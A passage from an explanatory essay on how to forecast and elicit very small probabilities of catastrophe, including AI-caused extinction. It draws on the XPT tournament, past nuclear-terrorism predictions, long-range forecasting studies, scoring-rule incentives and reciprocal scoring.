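| Catastrophe, AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, any cause | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Extinction, AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
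| Extinction, AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 3%. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, that would imply about 0.3% by 2030, but they gave 0.02%, one fifteenth as much. Their medians imply a yearly risk of 0.0025% until 2030, then 0.054% until 2050 and about 0.04% after that. The superforecasters' medians also imply a very low risk at first, but it keeps rising, to about 0.0015% a year from 2030 to 2050 and 0.007% a year in the second half of the century. These yearly figures are rough because the median for each date may come from a different person. Even so, dividing either group's forecast for 2100 evenly across the years would badly misrepresent what that group expected by 2030.

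This pattern has two possible explanations. The experts may have believed that AI would become dangerous only after 2030. They may also have been more careful about forecasts that others would soon check. Karger and colleagues report in their journal paper on the tournament that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. If fear of embarrassment lowered the near-term numbers, the low figures for 2030 would partly reflect the tournament rather than the forecasters' real opinions. Forecasters might also have given higher figures for 2100 because nobody would check them soon.

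The experts were also an unusual sample. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in a relevant field gave 20% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 6% for extinction, well above the superforecasters' medians. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear weapons too, so part of the disagreement probably comes from differing general views of how fragile the world is.

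These forecasts are out of date, since the forecasters stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and much of the period to 2030 has already passed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so that result doesn't show which group's figures to prefer. In November 2025 the institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow experts' expectations about AI over time. A forecaster writing today should look for the newest estimate from such a panel, from Metaculus or from a recent expert survey, and check its date and how it defines the event before converting it to her own window.

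An old forecast can still be useful if a forecaster can replace the part that is out of date. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, some participants also estimated the risk of extinction assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the economy. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225% without this assumption, and the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1% with it. For the experts, the figures were 2% and 6%. Someone who now regards AGI by 2070 as almost certain can start from 1% and 6% instead of the lower figures. This updates the forecast for 2100 to reflect one change in beliefs, but it doesn't show how much of the risk falls before 2031.

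### Why people misjudge very small probabilities

A forecaster with a sound method still has to turn her opinion into a number, and people do this badly when the number is small. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* reports that in studies of repeated events, people overestimate the probability of rare ones. When making choices, the same people may act as if those events were less probable than they are, partly because they rely on small samples. If an event has a 1% chance of happening in each trial, a person who sees 20 trials has an 82% chance of never seeing it happen.

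Estimates near zero also have more room to err upwards than downwards. Suppose 98 people out of 100 give an event a probability of 0.01%, and the other two misunderstand the question and write 5%. The average is 0.11%, eleven times what almost everyone believes. The median is still 0.01%, which is a good reason to use medians for such questions. But a median doesn't help if most people make the same mistake.

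The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates. In a public survey connected with the XPT, 912 college graduates answered in percentages, and their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the organisers gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as a coin toss, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes US president. They then asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

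The first of these changes is a factor of 750,000, and neither answer deserves much trust. The survey's lower answer is hard to believe because it covers all causes together, yet is some 650 times lower than the superforecasters' median for extinction from non-human causes by 2100. Hadshar gives that median as 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. In a discussion of the results, one reader argued that asking for percentages pulls answers into the range from 1% to 99%. Another suspected that the examples of very rare events pulled answers down. This reader proposed repeating the survey with those examples written as percentages, and with odds illustrated by more common events, such as a roll of a die. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's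 participants, since most experts already had opinions about the risks and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be large, since a format that changed an expert's answer by a factor of only 100 would turn 1% into 0.01%.

Superforecasters' usual practice does not prepare them very well for estimating very small probabilities. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the superforecasting programme used questions that resolved quickly because it aimed to help intelligence analysts make better judgements. The events it asked about had probabilities between 10% and 90%. A person can become very good at telling 60% from 70% without learning to tell 0.1% from 0.001%. Tetlock and colleagues were replying to critics who accused the programme of claiming to assess rare disasters, which Tetlock and colleagues say was never its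 aim.

The XPT's own figures show another sign of trouble. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and non-human causes add up to about 0.47%, but their median was 1% when the organisers asked directly about extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up, and the forecasters may have been sensibly allowing for causes not on the list. They may equally have found it hard to give a number below 1% for something as broad as human extinction.

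*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its five topics for future research. In the meantime, a forecaster can at least check her answers against each other. She can write the probability both as a percentage and as odds, and decide whether she believes both, because many people find "0.1%" negligible but "1 in 1,000" worrying, though the two are equal. She can then ask whether she thinks the catastrophe is more likely than an event whose frequency she knows.

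It also helps to estimate small probabilities in parts. Someone who can't choose between 0.01% and 0.001% for extinction might find it easier to say that a global catastrophe has a 1% chance in five years and that one such catastrophe in 200 would kill everyone. The product is 0.005%. The one-in-200 figure is still a guess, but about a specific claim that other people can dispute.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

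A very small probability can also come from a calculation, such as a physicist's estimate that an experiment will destroy the Earth. In that case the reader has to consider how likely it is that the calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

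P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, she puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, which makes the total just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

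One in a thousand is a low estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. Errors can occur in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the arithmetic. Even arithmetic errors are quite common. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, although lives depend on it. If the theory has a 99% chance of being adequate, the model has a 95% chance, and the arithmetic has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole argument has about a 93% chance of being sound.

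The correction matters mainly for tiny probabilities. The table assumes a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is.

| Result of the argument | After allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0101% |
| 0.02% | 0.0298% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.91% |

The lowest figure in the table is the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030, and the correction multiplies it by about 100. That would be unjustified if they had already allowed for being wrong, as a good forecaster should. In that case, the formula can be used to test their number. A forecaster who reports 0.0001% and admits a 1% chance that her main argument fails must believe that, even if it fails, the probability of extinction is below 1 in 10,000. If she doesn't believe that, she should report a higher number. Some people do believe it about AI before 2030, because they think the remaining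 time is too short for any route to extinction.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flaw could mean that the risk is lower than the report claims. But there is almost no room below one in a billion, so practically any other figure would be higher. Some chance of error always remains, though they argue that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, both will be flawed only once in 10,000 cases. Two forecasts do not reduce the chance of error in this way if they rest on the same belief about the speed of AI progress.

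The hardest number in the formula to estimate is the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the table's first row, lowering it from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the corrected figure from about 0.01% to 0.0002%. The forecaster has to estimate it from what she would believe without the argument, which for a new technology is a prior based on very little historical evidence.

The same reasoning lowers very high forecasts. Suppose someone's argument gives a 90% chance of catastrophe within five years, but she admits a 30% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case she would put the risk at 1%. Her forecast should be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 63%.

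## Checking the forecaster's track record

A reader who can't judge the argument behind a forecast can check how the forecaster's earlier forecasts turned out. The ideal record for judging a five-year forecast of existential catastrophe would contain many forecasts, made about five years ahead, of events about as improbable as the catastrophe. Nobody has such a record, so the reader has to decide how much weight to give a partial one.

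### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated disasters a 10% chance, and none of them happens. If her probabilities were right, she would see this result 35% of the time, so it is hardly evidence against her. After 29 such forecasts without a disaster, the figure falls to 4.7%, and it is reasonable to conclude that 10% was too high. Testing smaller probabilities takes much longer runs of forecasts. The table is based on the common cut-off of 5% and the assumption that she can find 50 unrelated questions a year.

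| Probability given each time | Forecasts without an event before it looks too high | Years of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Less than 1 |
| 1% | 299 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 600 |

A perfect record on rare events is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If someone has given 300 independent disasters a 0.01% chance each and none has happened, her record shows only that such disasters probably occur less than about 1% of the time. If a rival's forecast of 0.5% for each were correct, there would still be a 22% chance that none happened. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* forecast events has happened, the upper limit on their rate is about 3/*n*.

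It is much easier to discredit high forecasts than to confirm low ones. A forecaster who regularly gives disasters a 10% chance can build up a bad record within a few years, but nobody lives long enough to prove that their 0.01% forecasts deserve trust.

These figures also assume that the events are independent, which disasters rarely are. Suppose that a financial crisis comes one year in twenty and ruins 6% of a country's banks, and that no bank fails in other years. A forecaster who gives each of 300 banks a 0.3% chance of failing next year is right on average. In 19 years out of 20 she will look slightly too pessimistic. In the crisis year she will look far too optimistic, because 18 banks will fail when she expected about one. Her 300 forecasts for a single year therefore provide little more evidence of her accuracy than one forecast about whether a crisis is coming.

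### Disasters that experts expected by a certain date

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, chair of the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 experts on national security and the spread of weapons, and received 85 replies. As Lugar (2005) reported in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, he asked for the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world". The median answer was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten, and the means were 16.4% and 29.2%. The medians are at least consistent with each other, since a 10% risk in each of two five-year periods gives a 19% risk over ten years.

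No such attack happened in those ten years. The experts' median forecast implied an 80% chance of that, so the outcome doesn't show that they were wrong. It does refute the four people who answered 100%. In December 2009 a writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy, remarked that 2010 would have to be a very gruesome year for the five-year estimates to have any validity. This is a common mistake, because a 10% forecast can be good even if nothing happens. Even Lugar's combined figure for nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks, which was as high as 50% over five years, left an even chance of no attack.

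The same experts were too pessimistic on another question. Their median estimates were that two more countries would acquire nuclear weapons within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. The only country that might count is North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. Of the 63 people who answered the question about twenty years, only three had expected fewer than two new nuclear states. This suggests that the group was too pessimistic about nuclear security in general, which is some reason to distrust its estimates for an attack too. Lugar also chose people whose opinions he valued rather than a random sample, and warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. None of them thought that their own country was spending too much on stopping proliferation.

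Graham Allison, a professor of government at Harvard, gave a higher figure at about the same time. In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror* (2004), he warned that unless Washington changed course quickly, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States would be "more likely than not in the decade ahead". His book *Nuclear Terrorism*, from the same year, contains almost the same sentence. *Nuclear Terrorism: Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?* (2018) describes the forecast more broadly, as covering a terrorist bomb anywhere in the world. In it, he also describes betting colleagues $51 against their $49 that such a bomb would explode by the end of 2014. An attack somewhere in the world is more probable than an attack on the United States, so a person who gave the narrower event 51% should have given the broader one more.

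Allison lost those bets, but he denies that the loss proves him wrong. A coin weighted to land heads 51% of the time will often land tails, and one toss reveals very little about the weighting. He then repeated the forecast, putting the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher. That deadline has also passed without an attack. If 51% was right for both decades, the chance of no attack in either was 24%. If the true figure was 1% a decade, the chance was 98%. The two misses therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of about four, which is useful but far from decisive evidence. At 51% a decade, the chance of seeing no attack would fall below 5% only after five decades, so Allison is about right that a proper test would take a lifetime.

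Allison's 2004 forecast was also conditional on governments staying "on autopilot", as he put it in an article on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center. But by 2018 the United States and its partners had removed all the material usable in nuclear weapons from more than a dozen countries and had killed or captured most of the people behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nobody can say for certain whether that was enough to cancel the forecast. The 2018 version had no such condition, so it is a fairer test. Allison argues that it hardly matters whether the odds are 51% or 15% when the consequences would be so terrible, and he admits that he may have slipped from analysis into advocacy. For a reader who wants to use his probabilities, this admission is more worrying than the two misses.

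The British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow went further and claimed certainty. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 address, he declared that within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off". He expected the explosions to come from accident, folly or madness, so this was not quite a prediction of nuclear war. It also applied only if there was no agreement to stop nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests, so that condition was only partly met.

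Snow based his certainty on statistics. If enough states make enough bombs, he argued, some will explode. That is true in the long run for any constant hazard, however small, but it gives no date. For the probability to reach 99% within ten years, the hazard would have to be 37% a year, and Snow gave no reason to think it was that high. He also expected China "and several other states" to have stocks of bombs within six years. China did test one in 1964, but no large group of other new nuclear states appeared.

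Humanity would have survived any of these disasters, so a forecaster who was right could have received credit. No one would be left to record a correct forecast of extinction, so every extinction forecast whose deadline has passed must have failed, however skilled the forecaster was. A long list of failed extinction forecasts is therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than an equally long list of failed forecasts of nuclear attacks.

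### What the XPT's forecasters got right by 2025

The XPT is a better test than these scattered predictions, because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and many people answered the same ones. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group from the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of that sample at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

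However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would also have beaten Lugar's experts, Allison, and Snow, and its forecasts about extinction will be correct for as long as humans survive. But it can't help anyone decide how much to spend on prevention, because it gives every new danger a probability of zero.

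The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend. Someone with several forecasts should probably use the median instead of looking for the person with the best record. The median would have been little help on AI progress, though, because most of the XPT's forecasters underestimated it. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

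| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had also bet on the olympiad result. Given these figures, the AI experts' higher forecasts of catastrophe probably deserve a little more weight too. But all four results reflect language models improving faster than people expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. They also concern only how soon powerful AI will exist, so a forecaster could have been right about all four and still be badly wrong about whether such a system would kill anyone.

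Knowing a field did not always make forecasts more accurate. Both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

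The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range views to trust. If the most accurate forecasters had tended to give low probabilities of extinction, for example, everyone else would have had a reason to lower theirs. But the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Skill may still be relevant to long-range forecasts. With only 38 questions and groups that scored so similarly, the organisers could measure skill only roughly, and a rough measure can hide a real correlation.

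The next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after the tournament. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Eight years is longer than the five-year window, so this batch should be a much better test of forecasting over that horizon.

### Forecasts made ten and twenty-five years ahead

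Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for records of past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. He did the work for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. A 1964 prediction of "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, for instance, could mean one universal vaccine or the wide use of several ordinary ones. Some precise forecasts were also hard to check. Researchers checking a 1967 prediction that 232 million Americans would be 14 or older by 2000 found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

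Even clear forecasts seldom included a probability, so nobody could check their calibration. Muehlhauser also found few comparisons between forecasts and a simple rule, and little sign that anyone had planned to check the results, so the forecasters may not have tried very hard. The Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters, avoided most of these faults, but most of its forecasts covered only one to six months, at most a tenth of a five-year window.

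*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) later filled part of this gap. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chances that borders would move or regions break away. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. The table gives average Brier scores over the three periods; lower scores are better.

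| Subject | Changes within 25 years | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 of 42 questions | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 questions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists' forecasts about nuclear weapons easily beat a rule that always predicted no change, over both 10 and 25 years. They also beat a rule that always gave the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, measures how often a forecaster would give a higher probability to a country that acquired nuclear weapons than to one that did not. Over 25 years, the specialists would do so 97% of the time and the others 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders.

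So people can forecast some things decades ahead, and knowing the subject sometimes helps. The study also casts doubt on the idea that Lugar's experts were gloomy because specialists exaggerate the dangers in their own field, which makes their work look more important. Tetlock and colleagues had expected such exaggeration, but specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than the other forecasters did. The average forecast for border changes was too low.

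As support for a forecast of catastrophe, the study has three weaknesses.

- **Few events.** The five nuclear "changes" come from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both years' questions. India and Pakistan tested their bombs within weeks of each other in 1998, so they were hardly independent.
- **The wrong rarity.** The researchers chose subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. They deliberately left out anything whose rate of change was close to zero.
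- **A coarse scale.** Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and the instructions told them to round down to zero if the probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero. Such an answer could mean 4% or one in a million.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years. If nobody does, that question will stay open until 2097.

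### Ordinary questions and extreme events

A long and excellent record on ordinary questions might still be no evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes. Nassim Taleb, a writer on rare events, and his co-authors raised this objection in 2022, calling superforecasting a "masquerade" that assessed extreme risks with sports-like tournaments instead of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events in a series. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, restate the worry with an example. A 10% gain in accuracy about next year's small changes in global temperature is worth nothing if the same forecasters miss a 1 in 10,000 chance of a sudden 3°C rise.

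Statistical theory supports Taleb here. A rainfall forecaster can be well calibrated overall but badly wrong about the heaviest storms. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, point out that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish a forecast that is correct across the full range of outcomes from one that is wrong only at the extremes. They propose looking separately at cases above a high threshold, checking how often they occur and how far they exceed it. They applied the method to rainfall in Europe, where there are enough very wet days to count. Researchers could try something similar with forecasts of deaths in wars or epidemics, but not with forecasts of extinction, because there are no cases above the threshold.

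On any single event, the Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for exaggerating a small risk. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.01% and she says 1%, which is 100 times too high. Her expected score is worse by only about 0.0001 than if she had given the true probability. If she says 60% for an election result with a true probability of 70%, her expected score is worse by 0.01, a penalty 100 times as large. A tournament winner could therefore exaggerate every rare risk a hundredfold and barely drop in the rankings. The log score does better, with expected penalties of 0.009 and 0.022, but it still penalizes the small error about the election more.

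Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also argue that nobody can avoid judging how probable extreme risks are. Taleb and his co-authors want society to take precautions against disasters that could spread through a whole system, even at the risk of many false alarms, but they accept that some claims of danger are frivolous. Someone has to decide which ones, or anybody with a frightening story about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, a physics machine, could demand that they be stopped. This part of their reply seems right, because deciding which dangers are frivolous requires judging how probable they are.

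Tetlock, Lu and Mellers illustrate the trade-off with curves based roughly on earlier tournaments. To catch half of the real dangers, a superforecaster would raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases, and an ordinary forecaster in 31%. Catching 99% of the dangers would increase those rates to 90% and 96%. They intend the curves to show that better forecasting and greater caution can work together. The curves also show that a better forecaster would only slightly reduce false alarms for someone determined to miss almost nothing.

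In their reply to Taleb, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede most of the points about track records that his argument depends on. They see sound statistical reasons to expect that training improves forecasts less as events become rarer. Nobody has tested how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears, and they accept that it could take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about the rarest events. A superforecaster's record is a good sign that she handles evidence and numbers carefully, but it is only weak evidence that her 0.01% estimate for a catastrophe is better than an expert's 1%.

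### The records of AI forecasters

AI systems can supply many more cases, since they can answer thousands of questions in a day, but they have no record on five-year forecasts. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so in October 2026 even its earliest forecasts are less than four years old. A model released this year can have a record of only a few months on questions whose answers nobody knew when it forecast them.

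In a public tournament from July to October 2023, GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median of the human forecasters and about as accurate as answering 50% every time. Today's systems are far more capable, so that result is weak evidence of how well they forecast. Developers can test a new model on old questions, such as five-year forecasts from 2019, but the model may have learned the answers during training. Thousands of forecasts about the same five years would also not be independent, because a single war or financial crisis could change many of the outcomes at once.

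## Rewarding honest forecasts when the event would prevent payment

Track records are weak evidence about rare disasters, so forecasters' effort and honesty matter even more. A proper scoring rule encourages both only if forecasters value their scores equally whether or not the event happens, which they rarely do when the event is a catastrophe.

### How unequal payment changes the best forecast

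Suppose a forecaster's score counts *w* times as much if the event happens as it does if the event doesn't happen. She believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*. Her expected Brier score, with this weight, is

*wp*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

A slightly higher report reduces the first term at the rate 2*wp*(1 − *q*) and increases the second at the rate 2(1 − *p*)*q*. Her expected score is lowest, and therefore best, where the two rates are equal:

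*q* = *pw*/(*pw* + 1 − *p*).

If *w* is 1, her best report is her true probability, *p*. In general, she does best by multiplying her true odds by *w*. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so with a weight of 1.5 she should report odds of 1.5 to 9, or 14.3%. The formula also holds for every other proper scoring rule, including the log score, because the weight affects her choice exactly as a change in her belief from *p* to *q* would.

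| True probability | Best report, *w* = 0 | Best report, *w* = 0.5 | Best report, *w* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0% | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 33.3% | 60% |
| 90% | 0% | 81.8% | 93.1% |

For human extinction, *w* is zero, since nobody will pay or collect. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives a milder example from business. A manager asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the adviser can expect to earn the most by reporting a probability of zero, even if bankruptcy looks likely.

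A weight of zero is worse than a weight of 0.5 because an organiser can't correct for it. If she knew that every forecaster had a weight of 0.5, she could calculate from a report of 5.3% that the forecaster's belief was 10%. With a weight of zero, a forecaster who believes 90% and one who believes 1% both report zero.

Intermediate weights apply to disasters that people survive. A forecaster might think there is a 50% chance that the organiser could still pay after a pandemic that killed 15% of humanity. If she would value the money as much as before, her weight is 0.5. If there were little left to buy, she would value the money less and her weight would be lower.

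The risk of missing a payment weakens the incentive to forecast honestly only when the chance or value of payment depends on the outcome. If the organiser scores one forecast in ten, chosen by lottery, a forecaster's expected payment falls by the same proportion whatever happens. The weight stays at 1, and honest forecasting is still the best strategy.

The weight can also be greater than 1. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) discusses earlier work on the "forecaster's dilemma", in which old forecasts get far more public attention after an extreme event, such as the 2008 financial crisis, than in quiet years. A commentator who cares mainly about fame therefore has a reason to exaggerate the probability of any disaster that his audience would survive. An official may exaggerate too, if the public would blame him more for missing a disaster than for a false alarm.

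### Impatience and early payment

A forecaster can have a weight above 1 even if the organiser pays reliably and nobody is watching. Suppose the question is whether a terrorist will explode a nuclear weapon within five years. The organiser pays at the end of the year in which this happens, or at the end of the fifth year if it doesn't. The forecaster believes the probability is 10%, with a constant hazard, and values a payment 20% more for each year sooner it arrives.

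On average, she values a payment that follows an explosion about 1.5 times as much as one at the deadline, so her best report is 14.3%. A more patient forecaster, who values a payment only 5% more for each year sooner it arrives, has a ratio of about 1.1 and should report 11%. The bias remains if the organiser instead asks whether five years will pass without an explosion. The impatient forecaster should then report 85.7% when she believes 90%.

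Hoga and Lehmann derive the same result for a question with two possible payment times. The weight is 1 + *pr*, where *p* is the probability that the event happens early if it happens at all, and *r* is the extra value the forecaster puts on early payment. The weight is 1 if early payment has no extra value or the event cannot happen early.

Impatience also distorts forecasts of dates. Suppose a forecaster is certain that an event will happen within five years and thinks every moment equally likely, which gives the first year a 20% chance. The organiser scores all her probabilities as soon as the event happens, using a version of the Brier score extended to dates. If she discounts later payments at a continuous rate of 20% a year, Hoga and Lehmann's formula implies that she does best by reporting 29% for the first year. They suggest that this could partly explain why people often expect new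 technology too soon. The XPT's forecasters expected several AI results too late, so other errors can outweigh this one.

### Do forecasters really respond to early payment?

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this bias on Metaculus, which awards reputation points under a logarithmic score soon after moderators decide an outcome. They sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand. The date of the answer was fixed for 775 of them, such as which party would control the US Senate after an election. Another 798 could be answered yes early, but no only at the deadline, such as whether Ukraine would cut Russia's land route to Crimea before 2024.

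A further analysis covered 202 forecasters who had answered at least 40 questions about events with a fixed date and at least 40 about events that could happen early. Events they gave a 25% chance occurred 23.2% of the time when the date was fixed, but only 17.1% of the time when the event could happen early. These figures are pooled, so a different mix of people or subjects could have produced the gap. Elections, for example, accounted for 25% of the forecasts on fixed dates but only 3% of the others.

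To deal with this, Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's results on the two kinds of question and weighted the forecasts to balance their topics, but the gap remained. For events that occur 30% of the time, their fitted model gives an average forecast of 32.9% if the date is fixed and 36.4% if the event can come early. For events that occur 70% of the time, the averages are about 70% and 79%. The gap is small for rarer events, with averages of about 14% and 15% for events that occur 10% of the time.

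The gap is real, but impatience may not be its main cause. For impatience alone to explain the difference between 23.2% and 17.1%, forecasters would need to value early points nearly 1.5 times as much as points at the deadline. In the nuclear example, a weight that large required a five-year window and a rate of 20% a year, whereas half of the Metaculus forecasts were for no more than 118 days ahead. People may be that impatient about points on a website, but they may also overestimate how quickly the world changes.

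Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low when a question asked whether something would *not* happen, as their theory predicts, and that a mental bias would be unlikely to reverse in this way. This is evidence against a general tendency to say yes, but not against a tendency to overestimate change, because someone who overestimates the chance that a government will fall will also underestimate the chance that it will survive. The questions weren't randomly assigned to different payment rules, and forecasters' private beliefs can't be observed. A controlled experiment, which Hoga and Lehmann also call for, could help by giving everyone the same questions and paying half of the forecasters when the event happens and the other half at the deadline.

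They consider four remedies and find drawbacks in each. An organiser could increase payments over time to offset forecasters' impatience, but she would need to know how impatient they were. She could offer no rewards, but that would remove a reason to do careful work, and people would still care about their reputations. She could correct the forecasts afterwards, but only if she knew exactly how people had distorted them.

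For most purposes, Hoga and Lehmann prefer to ask whether the event will have happened by a fixed date, and to pay nobody until then. The organiser loses information about timing unless she asks about several dates. For a disaster that people would survive, this method seems the right choice with a five-year window. Forecasters might not care much about a payment five years away, but they would have no reason to exaggerate.

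None of this helps with extinction, because a payment after the event has a weight of zero, however large it is. The forecaster has to receive her reward beforehand. Two bettors can do this by having one pay the other in advance, but an organiser who wants to reward accuracy before the deadline can only compare the forecast with other people's opinions.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying forecasters for predicting one another. The method works as follows.

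1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two independent teams.
2. Team members research the question, discuss it among themselves and each enter a forecast.
3. The organiser finds the median forecast of each team.
4. She pays each person according to the squared distance between that person's forecast and the other team's median. A smaller distance earns more.

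The organiser can do all this in days, so payment doesn't depend on anyone surviving. The difficulty is showing that forecasters will aim for the truth when they are paid only for agreeing. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If they all answer zero, none of them can gain by being the only one to change, so they may all keep giving the lazy answer.

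If Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious work, they can match that person only by doing it themselves, and 500 million becomes the only stable answer. This argument also requires everyone to believe that serious work leads to the same number. That belief is plausible for next month's COVID-19 case count but much less plausible for AI and extinction, since four months of discussion in the XPT left the groups far apart.

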